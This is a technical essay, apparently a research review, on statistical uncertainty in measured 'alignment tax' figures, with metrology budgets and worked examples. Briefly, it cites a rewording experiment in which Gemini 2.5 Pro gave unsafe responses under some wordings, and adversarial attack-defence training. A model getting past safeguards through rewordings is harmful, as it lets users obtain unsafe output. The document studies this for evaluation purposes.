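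Someone who had only the two scores might treat them as independent. The standard error would then be √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.77 × 0.23/1,000), or 1.84 pp, and the interval would run from −0.7 to 6.7 pp. This interval includes a tax of zero, while the interval from the paired analysis of the same data excludes it. In Miller's formula for paired comparisons, this example corresponds to a correlation of 0.62 between the two sets of marks.

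The two scores do not determine b and c. A tax of 3 pp could come from 3% of answers getting worse and none getting better, which would give a standard error of 0.54 pp. At the other extreme, 23% could get worse and 20% better, for a standard error of 2.07 pp. A reader can still work out how many answers could have changed before the tax became indistinguishable from zero. The tax d is larger than two standard errors when

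b + c < d² × (1 + n/4)

Sun, Zhang and colleagues report a 1.5 pp loss on MMLU. Their published percentages are all multiples of 1/1,400, which suggests that they used about a tenth of MMLU. The loss is then a net 21 questions, and it passes the test only if no more than 7.9% of the answers, or about 110, changed. If 13% had changed, as in the example above, the standard error would be 0.96 pp and the loss would not be distinguishable from zero.

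The IFEval result is much firmer. The loss of 7.0 pp on 541 prompts exceeds its uncertainty unless two-thirds of the results changed, and even if the two models' results were unrelated, they would differ on only 48% of the prompts. A smaller tax can be better supported than a larger one if it is measured on a larger test. The SimpleQA tax is only 2.5 pp, but the result is clear. The model went from about 144 correct answers to 34, so at most 178 questions can have changed between correct and not correct, and the standard error is at most 0.31 pp.

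To protect capability, Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on a capability test lay entirely below the base model's. This rule is less sensitive than a paired test. With 1,000 questions and a base score of 80%, the score would have to fall by about 5 pp for the rule to reject the method, whereas a paired test with 13% of answers changed would detect a fall of 2.3 pp. The rule is a reasonable safeguard against severe damage, but a method that passes could still have a tax of 3 or 4 pp on each test.

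### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The 1.14 pp in the example describes uncertainty about questions that the researchers didn't ask. NIST AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Whether the 1.14 pp matters depends on which of the two the claim concerns.

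If the claim concerns only benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions isn't a source of error. What remains is the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. W is again the average variance between runs of the same question, here assumed equal for both models, and V is the variance in the true effect of training from question to question. With k runs of each model, the standard errors of the tax are

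SE(benchmark) = √(2W/(nk))

SE(generalized) = √((V + 2W/k)/n)

The total variance per question in the example was 0.1291. If W is 0.04, then 0.08 of the total comes from variation between runs and V is 0.0491. With one run of each model, the standard error is 0.89 pp for the tax in benchmark accuracy and 1.14 pp for the tax in generalized accuracy. Ten runs of each reduce these to 0.28 and 0.76 pp. More runs would bring the error for benchmark accuracy close to zero, but the error for generalized accuracy can't fall below 0.70 pp without more questions.

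A developer checking that a new model still meets a fixed acceptance test needs benchmark accuracy. A paper that concludes that safety training damages mathematical reasoning needs generalized accuracy, because its claim is about mathematics problems in general. Most papers word their conclusions this way. Generalized accuracy also requires a sensible definition of the population of problems. The 30 problems in AIME'24 all come from one year of one competition, so it is hard to justify treating them as a random sample of mathematics problems.

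Neither standard error covers changes to the configuration.

### Variation between training runs

A claim that a training method has a low alignment tax also applies to models that nobody has trained yet. Repeating the safety training with another random seed would change the order of the examples and therefore the resulting model. This variation matters when judging the method, but not when a company wants to compare one finished model with its predecessor.

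Yuan's eight training runs provide one estimate. The interval of about 2.5 to 4.6 pp for the average loss implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 pp between runs. Suppose that the same spread applied to the 3 pp example. With T for the standard deviation between training runs and t for their number, the standard error becomes

SE = √(T²/t + SE(items)²)

For one training run, the standard error is √(1.6² + 1.14²), or 2.0 pp, and the interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9 pp, so the tax is no longer clearly above zero. With five training runs, the standard error falls to 1.3 pp and the interval again excludes zero, but only narrowly.

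The other papers contain indirect evidence that the variation can be larger. *Mitigating Safety Tax* proposes reducing the tax by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it is trained on them. The researchers tested two versions of the rewriting prompt, one with "This is" and the other with "Below is". The resulting models differed by 7.4 pp on MATH-500 and by 6.2 pp on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so the difference there is about twelve times its standard error from the choice of questions, even without pairing. The paper treats the two averages, 48.7% and 46.5%, as evidence that the method is robust. The results also show that a trivial change in data preparation can move individual benchmark scores by more than many reported taxes.

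The same paper reports one experiment that varied the amount of safety data and another that varied the share of that data the model had rewritten. Both included training on 600 unmodified examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. A different draw of 600 examples may explain the gap, but a single training run can't reveal that source of variation.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues provide a milder case with a method that removes from each safety update the part that would interfere with general abilities. The method estimates this part from a small set of ordinary examples. With 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples, IFEval scores were 61.2, 64.3, 61.9 and 63.4%. The scores follow no trend and have a standard deviation of 1.4 pp. On MMLU the standard deviation was only 0.2 pp, so variation between training runs has to be measured separately for each benchmark.

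Scores also vary between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al., 2025) measures a benchmark's noise by how much scores vary between training steps. A tax calculated from the last checkpoint includes this noise. Choosing the checkpoint with the best capability score is worse, because it biases the tax downwards.

Any search over many models produces a similar bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own safety results, which are the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each problem. Through monitoring, they also found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, 26 of which were resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three of its leaderboard.

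Repeating the training is not always practical. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, and the researchers say this kept them from measuring variation between seeds. Their comparison is especially sensitive to this variation because the "before" and "after" models were trained separately from the beginning, on different data, so variation between training runs enters the difference twice.

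### Which claims survive

The losses that *Mitigating Safety Tax* reports for s1.1-7B are too large to attribute to any random error considered here. Without pairing, the choice of questions gives the four-test average a standard error of about 1.4 pp, compared with taxes of 17.1 to 39.3 pp. Variation between training runs could produce these losses only if it were several times larger than the paper's own comparisons suggest. A larger model, s1.1-32B, also lost 21.4 pp on average with DirectRefusal. The interpretation remains doubtful because the 5,000-token limit and the scores below guessing level suggest that missing answers account for part of the loss, and because the paper tested only one configuration.

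Its evidence for the proposed remedy is more mixed. Rewriting the data recovered 30.2 pp with DirectRefusal and 21.2 pp with R1-ACT, both far more than the noise. With STAR-1 it recovered only 3.4 pp, not much more than the 2.2 pp difference between the two versions of the rewriting prompt, so one training run of each kind isn't enough to establish that rewriting helped there.

In the results of Sun, Zhang and colleagues, the loss on IFEval exceeds its uncertainty. It also appeared in all six combinations of two models and three training procedures, ranging from 1.1 pp for one version of Qwen to 26.1 pp for one version of Llama, and chance would be unlikely to produce a loss in every combination. The loss on SimpleQA also exceeds its uncertainty, at least as a drop in correct answers. Judging the 1.5 pp loss on MMLU would require knowing how many answers changed.

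Most of the taxes in *SAVeR²* can't be judged either, mainly because AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, counts for a fifth of the average. One problem is worth 3.3 pp on that test and 0.7 pp in the average, which equals the tax reported for the new method on the 7-billion-parameter model. The published AIME scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, so each probably comes from a single run. In the earlier experiment on numerical precision, this model's AIME score had a standard deviation of 9.15 pp across runs that should have been identical. Noise of that size would contribute 2.6 pp to the standard error of the difference in averages, and pairing the questions would not remove it. Only one of the seven taxes, 5.6 pp for the Alpha-align method, would then exceed two standard errors.

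Because of the same uncertainty, the data do not support the paper's claim that its method effectively eliminates the tax, but they do not establish a loss either. The average loss of 0.7 pp has a standard error of 2.6 pp, so it is compatible with a loss of almost 6 pp. On LiveCodeBench, the model solved 56 of 166 problems with the method, compared with 66 for the original model. That loss would be distinguishable from zero only if the result had changed on no more than 25 problems.

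One large effect in *SAVeR²* exceeds the noise but is hard to interpret. Alpha-align lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 16.6 pp, but it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.2 pp and raised the smallest model's by 2.1 pp. Model size does not obviously explain this pattern. A failed training run or a change in answer format could, and repeating the run or reading the responses would help distinguish the two.

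*Alignment Pretraining* reports losses of 11 pp on ARC-Easy and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. These losses are several times their sampling error, so the choice of questions doesn't explain them. Both occurred in the model that received the additional texts throughout pretraining, with the rest of the data reshuffled. Two models that received the texts only near the end lost 2 pp on ARC-Easy and 3 to 8 pp on PIQA. They also lost 6 pp on MMLU, more than the 2 pp lost by the model with the larger average tax. The paper suggests the reshuffled data as one possible cause of such fluctuations. Without a second run of the baseline, the average tax of 2 to 5 pp can't be distinguished from ordinary differences between pretrained models.

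Yuan's loss of 3.52 pp is smaller than many of these figures but better supported, because the interval over training runs excludes zero. The study establishes a tax in that configuration, but the size of the tax is less certain.

Alignment taxes are harder to compare across papers than to judge individually. STAR-1 training lowered MATH-500 scores by 27.1 pp in *Mitigating Safety Tax* and by 2.4 pp in *SAVeR²*. Both papers started from reasoning models of about 7 billion parameters. Sampling error can't explain a difference of almost 25 pp. The starting models differed, and the training settings and length limits may have too, but neither paper varied these one at a time. The published figures therefore don't show whether STAR-1 damages one model more than the other or whether most of the gap comes from differences in training and testing.

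## How metrology builds an uncertainty budget, and what evaluators already have

The two STAR-1 results differ by almost 25 percentage points, and neither paper gives an uncertainty that would show how much of the gap needs explaining. Metrologists calculate such uncertainties with an uncertainty budget. The procedure works fairly well for benchmark scores, and some AI evaluators already use a statistical method that serves much of the same purpose. Both methods require a clear statement of what the score should measure.

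### The GUM procedure

National measurement laboratories once had similar trouble comparing results. In a survey of 32 of them in the late 1970s, almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common way to express uncertainty, but they did not agree on a method. The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) set a common method in 1993. Its current edition is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

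An analyst who follows the GUM starts by defining the measurand and then writes a measurement equation:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …)

Y is the measurand, and the Xs are the input quantities, which include everything that could noticeably affect the result. Known errors need correcting at this stage, and JCGM advises against widening the uncertainty to cover them instead. It also says that uncertainty figures are not meant to allow for blunders. By that standard, the 40-point gap on CyberMetric, where one decoding setting kept a model from answering in the required format, should be fixed rather than included in the budget.

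Each input then needs a standard uncertainty. In a Type A evaluation, the analyst calculates it from repeated observations. For the average of n independent readings with standard deviation s, it is

u = s/√n

A Type B evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or earlier experiments. If an error lies within ±a and the analyst has no reason to favour any value in that range, the standard uncertainty is a/√3. If values near the middle are more likely, a triangular distribution gives a/√6. Dividing the half-width of a published 95% interval by 1.96 gives the standard uncertainty.

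The two types differ only in where the number comes from. They don't correspond to random and systematic error, and the later steps use both in the same way. A Type B figure can be more reliable than a Type A figure, because a standard deviation calculated from a few observations is itself uncertain. According to JCGM, that uncertainty is 24% with ten observations and 52% with three.

A sensitivity coefficient c states how much the result changes when an input changes by one unit. The combined standard uncertainty u(y) then follows from

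u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) rᵢⱼ

The second sum runs over every pair of inputs, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero when all the inputs are independent. Multiplying by a coverage factor k gives the expanded uncertainty:

U = k · u(y)

With k = 2, the interval y ± U usually covers about 95% of the values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand.

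Suppose a technician wants to know how much length an aluminium bar about a metre long loses when a machinist polishes its ends. The average of ten readings is 1,000.43 mm before polishing and 1,000.31 mm afterwards, a loss of 0.12 mm. The instrument may read too high or too low by up to 0.05 mm. The bar's temperature may also have changed by up to 1 °C between the two sets of readings, and a bar of this length expands by 0.023 mm per degree. The measurement equation is

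loss = (R₁ − E₁) − (R₂ − E₂) − 0.023 × D

where R₁ and R₂ are the average readings, E₁ and E₂ the instrument's errors, and D the temperature before minus the temperature after. The best estimate of D and of both instrument errors is zero, but all three have an uncertainty.

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings before | Type A: ten readings, standard deviation 0.03 mm | 0.0095 mm | 1 | 0.0095 mm |
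| Readings after | Type A: ten readings, standard deviation 0.03 mm | 0.0095 mm | −1 | 0.0095 mm |
| Temperature change | Type B: within ±1 °C | 0.58 °C | −0.023 mm/°C | 0.013 mm |
| Instrument error | Type B: within ±0.05 mm | 0.029 mm each time | −1 and 1 | 0 with one instrument, 0.041 mm with two |
| Combined | | | | 0.019 mm with one instrument, 0.045 mm with two |

If the technician uses one instrument with a constant error, E₁ and E₂ are equal (correlation 1) and cancel, so the result is 0.12 ± 0.04 mm. With two separate instruments, the result is 0.12 ± 0.09 mm, and most of the uncertainty comes from the instruments.

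An alignment tax has the same form, with the configuration in place of the instrument. Cancellation can fail if the instrument's error changes along with the bar. For example, an optical instrument might read polished surfaces differently from rough ones. Safety training can similarly change a harness's error by changing how a model phrases its answers.

### Definitional uncertainty and "accuracy on MMLU"

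No definition of a measurand is complete. JCGM gives the example of the thickness of a sheet of material at a stated temperature. If the definition doesn't say where on the sheet to measure, the different thicknesses found at different places are all correct. In its vocabulary of metrology, JCGM calls the resulting uncertainty definitional uncertainty and describes it as the practical minimum for any measurement of that measurand. A more detailed definition can reduce this uncertainty where a better micrometer can't, but the new definition specifies a different measurand, which has its own definitional uncertainty.

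How much detail a definition needs depends on the accuracy required. Someone who measures a one-metre steel bar to the nearest millimetre can ignore its temperature. If they measure it to the nearest micrometre, the definition has to include a temperature, because one degree changes the length by about 12 micrometres. In the same way, "accuracy on MMLU" may be precise enough for a claim that training lowered a model's score by 40 percentage points, but not for a claim that it lowered the score by 3.

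The phrase leaves open whether the model sees solved examples, whether it may reason before answering, and whether a refusal counts as wrong. The average could be over questions or over subjects, and averaging over subjects gives small subjects more weight. The claim could cover only the published questions or all questions of that kind.

Hugging Face compared three implementations of MMLU and found that LLaMA-65B's highest and lowest scores were about 15 percentage points apart, although both fit the description "accuracy on MMLU". More test questions could not have resolved this difference, but adding "with five examples, scored by the letter of the answer" to the definition would exclude the implementation that scored whole answers and leave two that nearly agreed.

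A definition can also be too narrow to be useful. Accuracy under one exact prompt has almost no definitional uncertainty, but few readers care about that prompt. Researchers can report a small uncertainty if their claim is equally specific, but it is a mistake to attach that uncertainty to a more general claim, which has a larger one.

Metrologists disagree about how to define measurement uncertainty. A 2023 introduction to the GUM describes it as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after a measurement. In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) object that this presupposes a single true value, whereas most measurands have some definitional uncertainty. They want to keep and broaden the original approach, which treats uncertainty as the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. That approach suits benchmarks better,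 because LLaMA-65B has no single true accuracy on MMLU until someone specifies the scoring method.

### Generalizability theory and total evaluation error

AI evaluators already have a close relative of the GUM in generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. A student's essay mark depends on the student, but also on the question, the examiner and the day. A generalizability study, or G-study, varies several of these at once and estimates how much variance each one causes. A decision study, or D-study, uses those estimates to predict how precise a different test would be, such as one with six questions and two examiners.

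Messing's "total evaluation error" applies the theory to language models. It describes each individual result as a sum:

result = overall average + item + prompt + temperature + model + interactions + noise

"Model" can mean the tested model or the judge, depending on the experiment. The five interactions are item with prompt, item with temperature, item with model, prompt with temperature, and prompt with model. The noise includes variation between repeated calls and any differences between combinations that the other terms don't explain. For agents, a different harness counts as a different prompt.

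Messing treats items and prompts as random draws from larger sets, because researchers usually want their conclusions to apply to items and prompts they didn't use. Temperatures and models count as fixed, because researchers usually pick them on purpose.

Once a pilot experiment has estimated the variances, a formula gives the expected variance of the average score under a new design. For N items, V prompts, M models and R repeated calls, and without the temperature terms, it is

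σ²ᵢ/N + σ²ᵥ/V + σ²ₘ/M + σ²ᵢᵥ/(NV) + σ²ᵢₘ/(NM) + σ²ᵥₘ/(VM) + σ²ₑ/(NVM) + σ²ᵣ/(NVMR)

The letters i, v and m stand for item, prompt and model, and two letters together mark an interaction. The last two terms are the unexplained differences and the variation between repeated calls. A source of error shrinks only if the design averages over it, so adding items does not reduce the prompt term σ²ᵥ/V.

The formula can show how best to divide a fixed number of calls between items and prompts. Consider an example in which a model has 80% accuracy, prompts have a standard deviation of 2 pp, and the other terms are ignored. With 1,200 calls, using 1,200 items under one prompt gives a standard error of 2.3 pp, slightly better than the 2.5 pp from 300 items under four prompts. With 4,800 calls, using 1,200 items under four prompts gives 1.5 pp, better than the 2.1 pp from 4,800 items under one prompt.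 Adding items is more effective than adding prompts until the error from items falls well below the error from prompts.

### Results on MMLU

Messing ran three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats of every combination, and scored the responses with an answer key rather than a judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, the interaction between questions and models for 10.5%, and differences between models for 6.7%. The three terms involving the prompt together accounted for only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

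The 2.7% figure depends on the design as well as the models. It applies to an average over four prompts on a 200-question test. With a single prompt, the share would be about 10% by the same estimates. On the full set of about 14,000 questions, the variance due to the choice of items would be 70 times smaller, while the prompt's own effect would stay the same. The small share on 200 questions therefore doesn't show that prompts are unimportant on the full set.

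The figure also depends on which prompts count. A fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so the output limit cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because all prompt variants had to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Including that prompt and marking the unfinished responses wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable because the fifth prompt mostly tested whether the model guessed the required format. But an evaluator who used only that prompt might not have noticed the problem, and readers could not have detected it from the score alone.

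Messing then used the estimates to compare three ways of using the same number of calls. The "naive" method used one prompt and called the model three times for every question. The "standard" method also used one prompt but used its calls on new questions. The third, guided method began with a pilot of 30 questions, then followed the formula's projections by using the remaining 170 questions before adding prompts. The naive method's typical error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the guided method's, depending on the number of calls.

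The guided method also roughly halved the error of the standard method, but only at the larger budgets, where the standard method had run out of questions and its error had stopped falling. An evaluator with access to all 14,000 MMLU questions could have kept adding questions for much longer, so the advantage would have appeared at even larger budgets. The result applies more directly to small tests such as GPQA-Diamond, where evaluators can't easily add more questions.

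### Whether the intervals cover the right value

A 95% interval should contain the quantity it estimates in 95% of repetitions. On MMLU, the guided method's intervals contained it at least 97% of the time. The naive method's intervals did so only 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets.

The difference was larger in an experiment with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Messing had three judge models score each match under five prompts and took the average over all 15 combinations as the target. Ordinary intervals from one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 matches per sample, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. More data made the interval narrower without moving its centre towards the target, so coverage got worse. Intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and prompt kept coverage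 at or above 95%.

Those wider intervals can be too cautious. They allow for untested judges and prompts, but the target in this experiment was an average over the ones Messing used. In simulations with a fixed panel of this kind, the nominal 95% intervals covered the target 99 to 100% of the time. An interval therefore has to match the claim it supports, and should be narrower for a claim about these three judges than for one about judges in general.

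Current practice often falls short of either kind of interval. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. The coding benchmark SWE-bench reports no interval. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, bases its intervals only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Across its 17 models and six harnesses, the interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are tested in one harness, this interaction alone contributes √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points, to the standard error of their difference. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but intervals that also accounted for the harness separated none.

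### How the two methods correspond

The two methods share much of their mathematics. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory takes five readings of a 10-volt standard on each of ten days. Treating the 50 readings as independent gives a standard uncertainty of 13 microvolts for the average. Allowing for differences between days raises it to 18 microvolts. Prompts are like the days, because every answer collected under one prompt shares that prompt's effect.

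| GUM | Total evaluation error |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Average score over all acceptable items and prompts |
| Measurement equation | The sum of effects that makes up each result |
| Input quantities | Items, prompts, temperatures, models and repeated calls |
| Type A evaluation | Variances estimated from a pilot experiment |
| Type B evaluation | No counterpart |
| Sensitivity coefficients | All equal to 1, because the effects simply add up |
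| Correlations | Effects that two scores share, such as those of the same items |
| Combined standard uncertainty | Square root of the projected variance |
| Expanded uncertainty | 1.96 times that square root |
| Definitional uncertainty | No estimate, but rules on acceptable prompts limit it |

Evaluators have no counterpart to Type B evaluation, and this gap matters most in practice. If a pilot uses only one harness, it can't estimate how much results vary between harnesses, so the total uncertainty omits that variation. An analyst who follows the GUM can add a figure from other experiments, mark it as borrowed, and then draw up a rough uncertainty budget for a published alignment tax without repeating the work.

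Generalizability theory models the interactions explicitly and lets evaluators compare designs before running them. But Messing's formula gives the uncertainty of an average score. An alignment tax is a difference between two scores, so its formula must drop the shared effects and count the interactions twice. Messing also acknowledges that the framework leaves out the interaction between the tested model and the judge, a serious gap for safety scores.

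### Chosen configurations and small samples

Researchers can apply the formulas to prompts and harnesses they chose themselves, even though the formulas seem to require random draws, because a Type B evaluation in the GUM treats probability as a degree of belief. JCGM considers a method with a constant but unknown error. Repeating the measurement can't reveal the error, but the analyst can still use a distribution to describe how large it might plausibly be. Similarly, a reader who wonders whether an alignment tax would be similar in another laboratory needs to know how much it varies across the prompts that laboratory might reasonably use, even if nobody drew those prompts at random.

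That reply fails when researchers choose a configuration after seeing the scores. Messing cites evidence that developers tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the best result. If the scores of 27 equally good variants differ only by random error, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. An interval around that score is also centred too high, and a budget can't correct it unless the researchers disclose the selection. Averaging over configurations reduces the bias. With five prompts and three judges instead of one of each, the expected gain from picking the best of 27 fell from 56 to 32 points on the Arena's rating scale.

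The objection still partly applies when nobody selects configurations by their results, because someone has to decide which configurations are reasonable. Messing's fifth prompt shows how much can depend on that decision. A budget should therefore list the configurations it covers, and researchers should choose them in advance.

It is also hard to estimate from only two or three models how strongly configurations interact with models in general, but an alignment tax doesn't require this estimate. Researchers can calculate the tax separately under each of several configurations, and the spread of the results already includes the interaction for the two models being compared. The number of configurations then limits the precision. The coverage factor for a 95% interval is 2.26 with ten configurations and 4.3 with three, instead of the usual 2.

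This objection applies more strongly to borrowed estimates. The 3.5 points for Terminal-Bench come from 17 different models, and the figure for two versions of one model could be smaller or larger. Evaluators can use a borrowed figure to judge whether an effect might matter, but not to establish a tax of a few points.

### Category labels and worst cases

The GUM deals with quantities rather than categories such as "harmful" and "safe". Metrologists at Britain's National Physical Laboratory have begun to address this in their work on machine learning. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) argue that a trained model can take the place of the measurement equation, and that a measurement without an uncertainty is incomplete. They focus on models that predict quantities, such as a temperature.

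Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, extend the approach to categories. They point out that the current international vocabulary restricts the word "measurement" to quantities and that metrologists disagree about whether to keep this restriction. Their framework gives each possible category a probability and summarises the uncertainty in a single number. One option is the normalised entropy

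H = −Σ pₖ log_K(pₖ)

where K is the number of categories and pₖ the probability of category k. H is 0 when one category is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. If a response has a 70% probability of being harmful and a 30% probability of being safe, H is 0.88.

The objection doesn't hold for most benchmark scores, because the score is a share of labels, which is a quantity. Its uncertainty can include the uncertainty of the labels. If 100 of 1,000 responses each have a 70% probability of being harmful and the rest are certain, the doubtful labels contribute √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3)/1,000, or about 0.5 pp, to the standard uncertainty of the harmful-response rate. This assumes that labelling errors are independent; if a judge makes the same mistake on all 100, the error is much larger.

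The objection is stronger for graded labels. Bilson and colleagues note that the distances between ordered categories, such as stages of cancer, don't necessarily mean anything. Some safety tests count a refusal as 0, partial help as 0.5 and full help as 1, and average the numbers. Suppose one model gives partial help on 40% of harmful requests, another gives full help on 15%, and both refuse the rest. The first model looks worse, with a score of 0.20 against 0.15. If partial help counted as 0.25, the first model would score 0.10 and look better. An uncertainty budget can't determine which weight is right. Reporting the share of each category avoids the problem.

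An uncertainty budget usually describes an average, but people who depend on a model's safety may care about the worst case. In the rewording experiment by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe response to 27.8% of the requests under at least one of the five wordings. The model's highest rate for a single wording, plus two standard deviations, is only 23.1%. An interval for the average unsafe rate therefore gives no upper limit on how often a user who keeps rewording a request can get an unsafe response.

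Evaluators can define the worst case as a separate measurand, such as "the share of requests that get an unsafe response to at least one of these five wordings". The budget for that share can include uncertainty from the choice of requests and from the judge's errors. This is better than inflating the uncertainty of the average. JCGM rejects deliberately overstated, "safe" uncertainties because other people can't combine them correctly with their own results, and it leaves users to add a safety margin afterwards.

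The reply covers only the listed wordings, and an attacker can try others. The objection therefore still applies to claims about resistance to attack, which require an active search for failures. It matters much less for an alignment tax on mathematics or coding, because users have no reason to look for the prompt that makes a model perform worst.

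## A worked uncertainty budget for two alignment tax claims

Two invented papers illustrate an uncertainty budget for an alignment tax. Paper A reports that safety training lowered a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions from 80% to 77%, a tax of 3.0 percentage points (pp). Paper B reports a tax of 1.0 pp for the same model and training method. With plausible values for the main sources of error, paper A's result becomes 3.0 ± 4.5 pp. That range includes both 1.0 pp and zero, so the two papers don't conflict, but paper A hasn't established a tax either.

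### A measurand that both papers could share

"The alignment tax on MMLU" is too vague for two papers to measure the same thing. A workable definition would be the model's accuracy before training minus its average accuracy over repeated runs of the training method, under these conditions:

| Part of the definition | Specification |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | The MMLU test set in a named release |
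| Item population | Four-option exam questions of the kind in MMLU, all weighted equally |
| Admissible prompts | The model's own chat template, no solved examples, permission to reason, and a request to end with an option's label; wording and punctuation may vary |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, at most 8,000 tokens |
| Scoring rule | Free-form scoring that accepts a correct answer in any readable form and counts refusals and missing answers as wrong |
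| Safety level | A named judge with a published prompt labels at most 5% of responses to HarmBench harmful |

The budget needs a row for anything the definition leaves open. Prompt wording gets a row because it may vary, but the temperature is fixed and doesn't need one. NIST's *PT SOP 1 Draft for OWM Proficiency Tests* (2023) similarly requires a plan for comparing weights and measures laboratories to define the measurand explicitly, for example by stating whether a vessel's volume is the amount it contains or the amount it delivers.

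The safety level has to specify the judge. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, reports that 6.8% of adversarial requests succeeded against its defender when the judge was Qwen3Guard, and 25.7% when it was WildGuard or GPT-4o. Suppose that lowering the harmful-response rate by 1 pp costs 0.2 pp of accuracy. An error of 2 pp in the safety level would then shift the tax by only 0.4 pp, but a 19 pp difference between two papers' judges would put their taxes about 3.8 pp apart.

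### Paper A's budget

Paper A trained the model once and tested both versions once with a single prompt, so its data can supply only the first row of the budget. The other values are illustrative.

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Square | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1.14 pp | 1.30 | 25% |
| Prompt-by-model interaction | 1.5 pp | 2.25 | 44% |
| Training run | 1.0 pp | 1.00 | 19% |
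| Repeated runs | 0.5 pp | 0.25 | 5% |
| Answer extraction | 0.58 pp | 0.33 | 6% |
| Combined | 2.27 pp | 5.13 | |

The item row is the paired standard error from the earlier example, in which 13% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The prompt row assumes that the choice of prompt shifts each model's score by about 1.1 pp, independently for the two models. The extraction row assumes that the harness fails to read at most 1% of either model's answers. The error in the tax then lies within ±1.0 pp, and a rectangular distribution over that range has a standard uncertainty of 1.0/√3, or 0.58 pp.

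The 1.14 pp already includes chance differences in answers between runs, so the row for repeated runs should cover only shifts that affect a whole test session, such as a change in the server's hardware or in the hosted model. Otherwise, the table would count the same noise twice. Leaving the row out would reduce the expanded uncertainty only from 4.5 to 4.4 pp.

With a coverage factor of 2, the tax is 3.0 ± 4.5 pp, an interval from −1.5 to 7.5 pp. In one step of NIST's *SOP 29* (2019), a procedure for uncertainty analysis, the analyst compares the expanded uncertainty with the user's requirements. Paper A's result would satisfy a user who only needs to rule out a loss of 10 pp, but not one who wants to know whether the training does any damage.

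### Replacing the illustrative values

Variation between training runs depends strongly on the benchmark. *DACE* ran two safety training methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds each. The standard deviation was at most 0.1 pp on MMLU, 0.3 to 1.0 pp on GPQA and 1.0 to 1.8 pp on IFEval's prompt-level strict accuracy. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which isn't about safety, found 1.2 pp on GSM8K and either 0.1 or 0.8 pp on MMLU, depending on whether the model reasoned before answering. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but 1.0 pp looks far too high for MMLU in *DACE* and about right for GSM8K.

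Repeated tests of an unchanged model vary little on large benchmarks. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard deviation over five runs was 0.14 pp on MMLU-Pro and about 0.46 pp on GSM8K. MMLU-Pro has about nine times as many questions, so independent noise in individual answers would make its standard deviation about a third as large, which is close to the measured ratio. Most of this variation is therefore probably the kind the item row already includes, so the published figures are upper limits for the separate row.

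Small benchmarks are much noisier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, based on three runs of each of 14 models during the development of Olmo 3. In *RISE-RL* (2026), which tested each selected model three times, 62 of 96 results had standard deviations of 0.5 points or less, but those on GPQA ranged from 1.09 to 2.92. The largest standard deviation in *Jais 3* (2026) was 4.2 points, on a test of 100 questions. A standard deviation of 1.48 points in each score contributes 2.1 points to the standard uncertainty of the difference between two scores, so single runs on GPQA couldn't establish a 3 pp tax even if every other row in the budget were zero.

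Extraction failures also vary between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted the responses in which a search pattern found no answer. On MMLU, the share was 0.1% for Gemma-3 27B, 2.6% for Apertus 70B and 21.8% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. The assumption of at most 1% is reasonable for some models but far too low for others. It also depends on the extraction rule matching the prompt, and any mismatch should be fixed before drawing up a budget. In one CTI-Bench task that Berriche and colleagues audited, the prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the code accepted the last answer found anywhere. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses where at least one of them found an answer.

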